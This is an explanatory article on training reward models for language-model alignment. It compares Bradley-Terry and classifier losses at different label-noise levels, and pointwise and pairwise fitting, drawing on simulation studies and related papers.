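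According to Hugging Face, TRL's current defaults include a β of 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, as in the paper's runs on paired data. An older version of the documentation lists a default learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, 100 times higher. A replication therefore needs to report the TRL version, the learning rate and β.

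## Do classifiers make better reward models than Bradley-Terry training?

In simulations by Sun and colleagues, classifiers made better reward models than Bradley-Terry training when about 30% of the preference labels were wrong, but worse ones when fewer than 10% were. The simulations tested their argument that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. Bradley-Terry training uses the DPO loss and the classifier uses the BCE loss, both with a separate model's score in place of the implicit reward. Neither loss then involves a reference policy or the normaliser Z(x), so the scores can take any level on any prompt.

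### How the simulations worked

Sun and colleagues generated answers with Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without supervised fine-tuning. The prompts came from Anthropic's data sets on helpfulness and harmlessness, which have about 42,000 training prompts and 2,300 test prompts each. Open-source reward models stood in for human annotators, and their scores counted as the true rewards. A simulated annotator picked the better of two answers with probability

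sigmoid(sharpness × difference in true reward).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, with every true reward multiplied by the sharpness. Bradley-Terry training therefore models the annotators correctly, and any advantage for the classifier must come from limited data, the limits of the network or the training procedure. The formula also puts most of the wrong labels on pairs with similar rewards, where a mistake matters little. Mistakes by annotators who click carelessly or always favour long answers would follow a different pattern.

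The reward models were small and took as input an embedding of the prompt and answer. Gemma 2B computed all the embeddings, regardless of which model had written the answer. One reward model was a neural network with layers of 1,024 and 512 units, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The second was the same network trained as a classifier, and the third was a classifier made of boosted decision trees, built with the LightGBM library. Sun and colleagues didn't train boosted trees on pairs, because they considered a neural network the only workable choice for the Bradley-Terry loss. But RankBoost uses boosting to minimise a pairwise loss, so that comparison was possible. Without it, only the comparison between the two neural networks isolates the effect of the loss.

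Sun and colleagues judged each reward model by the true reward of the answer it scored highest out of 500 for each test prompt. They did more than 12,000 runs, covering all combinations of base model, data set, noise level, amount of data, pairing method, reward model and random seed. Because the embeddings stayed fixed, each run took less than half an hour on one processor core. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue for using stored embeddings to study reward models without GPUs.

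### Which method did better at each noise level

The table combines the error rates with the findings in the paper's main text and appendix, for 40,000 comparisons.

| Sharpness | Wrong labels, harmlessness | Wrong labels, helpfulness | Better reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 38% | Classifiers, in general |
| 0.7 | 33% | 34% | Classifiers, in general |
| 1 | 28% | 30% | Classifiers, in general |
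| 3 | 14% | 14% | Bradley-Terry, or level |
| 5 | 9% | 9% | Bradley-Terry |
| 10 | 5% | 5% | Bradley-Terry |

Classifiers overtake Bradley-Terry models somewhere between 14% and 28% wrong labels, a range that Sun and colleagues didn't test. Both methods got worse as the share of wrong labels increased, but the classifiers declined less.

The paper's main result, that classifiers generally do better, comes from runs with a sharpness of 1, as does the finding that they led at every amount of data from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. With more accurate annotators, the main result would have favoured Bradley-Terry training. The paper charts the results but gives no figures for the size of either method's lead, so it is hard to judge how much the choice matters in practice. Classifiers also did better on two other measures: how often the chosen answer beat the median answer, and its percentile among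 the 500.

### Why might noise favour a classifier?

Sun and colleagues offer an explanation after the fact. Bradley-Terry training learns how likely an answer is to beat a particular opponent, while a classifier learns how likely it is to win on average. The average varies less from case to case, so they conclude that the classifier's target is less noisy and easier to learn.

The variance of a target is signal, however, and noise is the variation in the labels that the target doesn't explain. In the earlier example of three answers with true rewards of 2, 0 and −2, compared equally often, a win-or-loss label has a total variance of 0.25. The Bradley-Terry probabilities explain 0.174 of this and leave 0.076 as noise. The classifier's target, the average win rate, is simpler because it ignores the opponent, but it explains only 0.124 and leaves 0.126 as noise, so the classifier's labels are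 noisier.

The gap between the two losses suggests another explanation, though it is a conjecture. When scores are close to zero, as they should be if the labels are very noisy, the losses for one pair are approximately

Bradley-Terry loss ≈ 0.693 − m/2 + m²/8

BCE loss ≈ 1.386 − m/2 + m²/16 + c²/4,

where c is the distance from the pair's midpoint to the classifier's threshold. The smaller m² term produces the familiar doubled margins, which don't affect the choice of the best answer, and the c² term is the penalty on midpoints described earlier.

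Suppose the score is a weighted sum of uncorrelated features of the embedding. Let d be the typical difference in a feature between the two answers in a pair, and s the typical distance of the pair's average from the overall average. The classifier then gives the feature

2 / (1 + 4s²/d²)

times the weight that Bradley-Terry training gives it. A feature that varies only within pairs gets twice the weight. If s equals d, the feature gets 0.4 times the weight, so it counts for a fifth as much relative to the other feature.

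The features that the classifier suppresses, such as those that mostly reflect the topic, vary a lot between prompts but little between answers to the same prompt, so comparisons within a prompt carry little information about their weights. Bradley-Terry training may give these features large weights by chance when the labels are noisy. Suppressing them would then help, but it would discard real information if the labels were accurate. The same trade-off arises in ridge regression, which shrinks all weights towards zero, and this trade-off would explain why the better method depends on how noisy the labels are.

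If this explanation is right, the classifier's advantage should shrink as the data grows. That fits poorly with the results of Sun and colleagues, who report that classifiers did better than Bradley-Terry models at every data size tested and improved more consistently with extra data.

The training settings might also explain the result. Every neural network used the same learning rate, 30-epoch limit and early-stopping rule. If those settings let Bradley-Terry training overfit to incorrect labels, stronger regularisation might have removed the classifier's lead. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that tuning each setup would very likely improve performance.

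### Comparing answers to different prompts

Sun and colleagues simulated both the usual comparisons between answers to the same prompt and comparisons between randomly chosen answers to different prompts. They found that the cross-prompt comparisons produced substantially better reward models, whichever loss they used.

Part of their explanation is that answers to different prompts tend to differ more in reward, so annotators make fewer mistakes. Suppose rewards follow a normal distribution, and the difference between two answers to the same prompt, multiplied by the sharpness, has a variance of 1. Annotators then label 67.5% of pairs correctly. If average rewards vary between prompts as much as individual rewards vary within them, comparing across prompts doubles the variance to 2 and raises the accuracy to 72.5%. (The paper attaches these percentages to the variance of a single reward,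 but they match the variance of the difference.)

More accurate labels don't guarantee a better choice among 500 answers to one prompt. Some of the extra accuracy comes from recognising which prompts get high-scoring answers, which doesn't help choose between answers to the same prompt. How much it helps to train on comparisons across prompts also depends on how diverse the answers are. When Sun and colleagues took ten answers per prompt and paired only the two in the middle of the ranking, training on same-prompt pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, and comparing across prompts helped a great deal. When they paired the best answer with the worst, comparing across prompts helped much less but did no evident harm. Randomly chosen pairs had reward differences about as small as those of the middle pairs.

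These results are encouraging for a loss that ignores pairing, because random comparisons across prompts also meet the earlier condition for win rates to rank answers correctly. Such comparisons make s equal to d/2 for every feature in the formula above, so a classifier and a Bradley-Terry model should learn nearly the same scores from noisy labels. If the conjecture is right, the classifier's lead should mostly disappear on this kind of data, which can be tested directly.

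The benefit may not carry over to human annotators or to DPO. A simulated annotator can compare a recipe with a poem by subtracting two scores, but a person may have no common scale for them. The reward models that supplied the true rewards may also lack a common scale, since training on same-prompt comparisons leaves each prompt's reward level arbitrary. In DPO, the normalisers of two different prompts wouldn't cancel, so the loss would no longer compare true rewards.

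### Evidence from numerical scores

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of learning from numerical scores, fitting each answer's score directly and fitting the differences between scores of answers to the same prompt. Both methods use squared errors, so the comparison is related to BCE versus Bradley-Terry training but does not test it. Lee and colleagues list the logistic case as an open question.

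They collected 1,000 prompts from seven data sets and generated 1,000 answers to each with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They then fitted linear scorers to the model's frozen internal features, using 800 prompts for training and 200 for testing. Each experiment used one of three existing reward models to provide the true scores. Regret here means how far the chosen answer's true score falls below the highest true score among the available answers.

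The pairwise scorer had significantly lower regret for all three reward models when each training prompt had at least 64 scored answers. With 512 answers per prompt, its regret was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% lower. Ordinary preference data has two answers per prompt, far fewer than the 64 at which this advantage became consistent.

The theory behind the experiment assumes that a score is the sum of a part the model can learn and a shift that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting the scores of two answers to the same prompt removes the shift, but in a pointwise fit it can appear as an effect of the answers themselves. For example, suppose an easy prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words with scores of 9 and 10, and a hard prompt has answers of 500 and 600 words with scores of 1 and 2. The longer answer scores higher on both prompts, but a pointwise line fitted to all four scores falls by 1.8 points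 per 100 words, while the pairwise fit rises by 1 point per 100 words.

This doesn't contradict the results of Sun and colleagues, because their classifier was trained on labels for which answer won, not on such scores. Comparing answers to the same prompt removes the shift. In the example, the winning answers average 400 words and the losing answers 300, so the classifier would also learn to prefer longer answers. Lee and colleagues also trained on scores without simulated annotation errors, and Bradley-Terry training did better in the earlier simulations when the labels were accurate.

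Pointwise fitting has an advantage when the answers to each prompt seldom differ in the feature that matters and there is no shift between prompts. In one artificial task, two groups of actions had different rewards, and only 2% of the sampled actions came from the less common group. The pointwise method's regret was only 0.004 lower with no shift, but 0.249 higher with the largest shift tested. Lee and colleagues also combined the two losses, using cross-validation to choose the weight, and the combination came close to the better method whenever the data contained both groups.

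In their review, Lee and colleagues report mixed results from other comparisons. Pairwise training did better than pointwise regression for mathematical reasoning in rStar-Math and for ranking speech quality. On Atari games, neither was consistently better. In Lee and colleagues' own mathematics experiment, which used tree search, pairwise training on binary preferences gave more correct final answers than regression on scores.

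### Full language models and policy training

Evidence from fully trained reward models is harder to find, partly because the meanings of "pointwise" and "pairwise" vary. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a pointwise reward model that scores one answer at a time and a pairwise one that reads both answers together. Both are built from Llama 3.1 70B, but the pointwise model uses the Bradley-Terry loss. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also defines the terms by what the model outputs. Comparing pointwise and pairwise models in this sense would not settle which loss is better.

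Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small output layer to a language model, as Lambert describes. If they train the whole network, the loss also changes the features on which the scores depend, which can cause problems that frozen embeddings prevent. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that Bradley-Terry reward models are prone to over-optimisation and generalise poorly to unseen inputs, which they link to too much variation in the size of the language model's internal feature vectors. The BCE loss might behave differently because it also restrains the level of the scores, but neither Sun and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues trained the language model in their main comparisons.

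Choosing the best of 500 answers is also an easier test of a reward model than training a policy with it. The answers all come from the original model, whereas a policy in training can move towards unfamiliar text that the reward model scores wrongly. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, point out that researchers know little about how a reward model's accuracy relates to the performance of a policy trained with it. Doubled margins are harmless when choosing among 500 answers, but they would matter again in training with a KL penalty.
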